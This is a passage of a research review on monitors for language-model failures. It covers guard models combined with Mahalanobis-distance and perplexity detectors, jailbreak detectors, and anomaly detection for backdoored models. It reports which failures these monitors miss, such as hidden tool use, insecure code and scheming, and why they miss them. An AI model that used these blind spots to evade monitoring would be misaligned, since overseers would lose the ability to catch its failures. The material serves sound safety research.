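The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 gets a total of 2. A deceptive one with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 95 gets 7.5, so the monitor flags it even though it looks safe from the guard score alone.

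Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ as high as possible without lowering recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not use the held-out failures to set it, whereas some early image detectors were tuned on the test outliers. They combined the two detectors by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them.

### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The table gives recall for monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

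| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
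| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already catches well. On the seven held-out failures alone, the two detectors together raise recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for more than 40% of that gain.

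Insecure code and both kinds of deceptive function call remain almost undetected, even though their activations stand out, at least in a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 32B. When Feng and colleagues plotted that model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and these three failures lay furthest from it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains on these failures, but recall started near zero and reached only 3.6% for missing tools, 3.2% for insecure code and 0.4% for hidden tool use.

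The weighted sum may be part of the reason, because a very low guard score can cancel a high distance score. An alarm that sounded whenever either score was high would avoid this. Feng and colleagues also note that a model's activations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant in training. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers.

The gain is smaller at a stricter threshold. If at most 0.5% of safe conversations may trigger false alarms, adding both detectors raises the guard model's average recall over the eight sets from 33.7% to 35.5%. With a 2% limit, recall rises from 44.1% to 50.2%.

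Two other methods helped less. Using the highest score among five guard models gave an average of 37.1%, slightly below a single guard model, because the five gave very similar scores. Feng and colleagues also prompted an instruction-following model to estimate how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding that estimate to the guard score raised the average to 41.2%, but using the estimate alone caught nothing with three of the six models they tried.

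### A larger guard model, or broader training data

Developers could also try to catch more failures by using a bigger guard model. Feng and colleagues compared three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and three of Gemma 2. The table gives average recall over all eight sets.

| Model | Parameters | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
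| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperforms a guard model about 20 times larger and takes much less compute to run. Perplexity requires a second small model, but the Mahalanobis distance adds little computation because it uses activations that the Qwen model already produces. The Qwen combination caught more of the scheming conversations (43.3% against 24.8%), but the larger model did better on controlling replies (86.3% against 74.2%).

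The largest Gemma model gained almost nothing from the two detectors together. Feng and colleagues suspect that its training settings were poor, because they used the same settings for every model size. Adding only the Mahalanobis distance raised its recall from 40.4% to 43.0%. Larger models therefore don't always gain from combining detectors, and the largest models tested are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

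Feng and colleagues also tested the more obvious remedy, broader training data, with Gemma 2 9B. For each of the seven failures, they trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six. On average, these guard models caught 51.8% of cases of the failure left out of their training, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall was 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool use.

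Some of this gain arises because the test sets are similar: training on one kind of deceptive function call helps with the other. To separate that effect from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues also trained guard models with only one extra failure each and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. That gave an average of 47.0%. They conclude that variety helps with some failures, such as scheming, but not reliably.

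The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six models could falsely flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could have flagged up to 6%, while the single model trained on everything was limited to 1%. But variety did not solve the problem either. The guard models trained on the other failures caught only 1.9% of insecure code and 61.2% of jailbreaks, while the original guard model with both detectors caught 70.0% of jailbreaks. Developers can use both remedies together, though the published tests do not combine them.

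### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A detector of unfamiliar conversations will also flag harmless ones. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the training data. The table shows the false positives for Gemma 2 9B at the usual threshold.

| Monitor | Average recall, eight sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
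| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model with prompted uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis, 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The monitor that used the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Its score depends much more on the language of a conversation than on some kinds of harm. Using perplexity instead gives most of the improvement in recall, with about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili.

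Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut these false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no change in average recall. So few examples were probably enough because the distance divides by how much the normal data vary in each direction. Suppose 40,000 training conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili ones lie 100 units from their mean. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance to about 6, which shrinks their distance from 100 to about 41.

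Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have confirmed that the conversations are harmless. That is plausible for a large, uniform group such as one language, but less clear for the many small groups in real traffic, such as rare dialects, specialist subjects and new file formats, because someone has to notice and check each one. Adding the harmless conversations as examples also makes the detector less sensitive to other conversations of the same kind. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't measure that loss of sensitivity.

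### What real traffic would do to these figures

Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so the false-alarm problem described earlier applies here too. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are failures of the held-out kinds. If recall matches the averages for Gemma 2 9B, the guard model catches about 31 of the 100, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raises this to 38. Either way, about 10,000 familiar, harmless conversations trigger alarms. If another 2% of the traffic is harmless but as unfamiliar as Swahili was, adding the distance catches the same seven extra failures but also causes about 19,700 extra false alarms. If developers have already added examples of each unfamiliar kind, and this works as well as it did for Swahili, the extra false alarms fall to about 1,500.

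Even the figure of 10,000 is right only if ordinary users write like the people behind the test conversations. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied the same threshold to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with stored harmless and malicious examples and flags unusual patterns. It flagged 11.6 to 27.2% of the real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model it monitored.

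Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but detectors then caught fewer attacks. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than an average of 41.6% of jailbreaks across twelve kinds. On Llama 3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 96.2% but caught only 17.4% at that limit. MOOD avoids this weakness of AUROC by reporting recall at a fixed threshold, but it sets the threshold on safe conversations from the same narrow source as its training data. Its 1% false alarm rate could therefore be several times higher with real users.

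Perplexity was a weak detector in these tests too, with a mean AUROC of 52 to 60%. But on three of the four language models, it caught every example of one kind of attack that the internal detectors almost entirely missed at the 1% limit. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend it as an additional signal, which fits how MOOD uses it.

Their experiments also show that detection depends heavily on the stored examples. Replacing 200 of MTK's malicious examples with ones resembling a particular attack raised detection of that attack on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, with false alarms limited to 5%. Average detection of the other eleven kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the same change didn't improve detection of the chosen attack and reduced detection of the other kinds from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples after each incident, as Feng and colleagues suggest for harmless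 conversations, may therefore have side effects that a developer has to measure each time.

### Jailbreaks as unfamiliar inputs

Several recent detectors treat jailbreaks as out-of-distribution inputs, so they don't need examples of a new attack to detect it. FrameShield, from *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), learns from harmless prompts how the framing of a request normally appears in a model's activations, then flags prompts that differ. It performed almost as well on harmful goals missing from its calibration data as on those included, whereas guard models in MOOD did not generalise in this way.

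A prompt can look harmless by itself. In *PROOD*, Tint argues that detectors miss important evidence when they ignore the model's response, and PROOD scores the prompt and response together. MOOD supports the general point, since three of its seven failures pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses.

Another approach is to generate unfamiliar data in advance and train on it. Abbas and colleagues had language models write outliers for toxicity classifiers, and also applied the method to classifiers that developers use when building language models. Feng and colleagues allowed no outliers in training because they wanted to measure how well monitors handle failures that nobody has foreseen.

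### Unusual reasons for an ordinary answer

Some failures may look normal in both the prompt and the reply. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag cases where a model produces an ordinary output for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") introduced the idea with a thought experiment in which a model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, but the computation behind it should differ. A detector would first learn the normal reason from cases without tampering, then check whether it still applies to a new case. People could then detect that the computation had changed without having to understand it.

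Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple versions of this. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like"). They trained the detectors on the models' activations from easy Alice-like questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

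The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives AUROC averaged over many detectors, for three of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparing city populations | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Judging sentiment | 48.8% | 52.8% |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no method worked across all models and tasks. On some tasks, Llama had not properly learned the quirk, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the quirk on populations and sentiment, so this doesn't explain the results there. Trying more detectors on the same activations helped little. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor were correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, which suggests that both methods were picking up the same differences. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may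 be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them in higher-stakes settings.

A more expensive method has produced much better results. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do not examine activations at all. Their method has three steps:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random near their trained values.
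2. It measures how each change affects the model's loss on the new input, treating the original model's own answer as correct, and on a set of trusted examples.
3. It calculates how closely these losses rise and fall together, and flags the input if the average correlation is low.

The reasoning is that two inputs handled by the same part of the network should suffer from the same changes. In symbols, the score for an input $x$ with answer $\hat y$ is

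$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big]$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ stands for the altered weights.

They tested it on models with backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a trigger, as in the "trojan" models described earlier. One model answered normally unless the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer, when it gave a hostile reply. The new method detected the triggered cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 55.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On a backdoor with a simple fixed trigger, it scored between 98.7% and 100%, even early in training, when the Mahalanobis distance scored about 78%.

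The method needs many passes through the model and gradient calculations, whereas an activation detector usually needs a single pass. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using their method to check what it flags. Their method also requires trusted examples for which the model reached the right answer in the normal way, and these may be hard to obtain.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) returns to activations but compares two models. It fine-tunes a reference model to reproduce the activations of the suspect model on harmless prompts, by minimising

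$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of harmless prompts. The reference never trains on prompts that set off a hidden behaviour, so the two models should agree on ordinary prompts and differ where the suspect model does something else. The size of the difference is the anomaly score.

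All these tests use behaviours that researchers added on purpose, usually by fine-tuning a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) instead analyses a family of models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. It warns that such behaviours may use the model's normal mechanisms instead of creating a separate one. If so, the activations may not look anomalous, and high scores on fine-tuned backdoors would be weak evidence that a detector can catch behaviours a model learns from its pretraining data.
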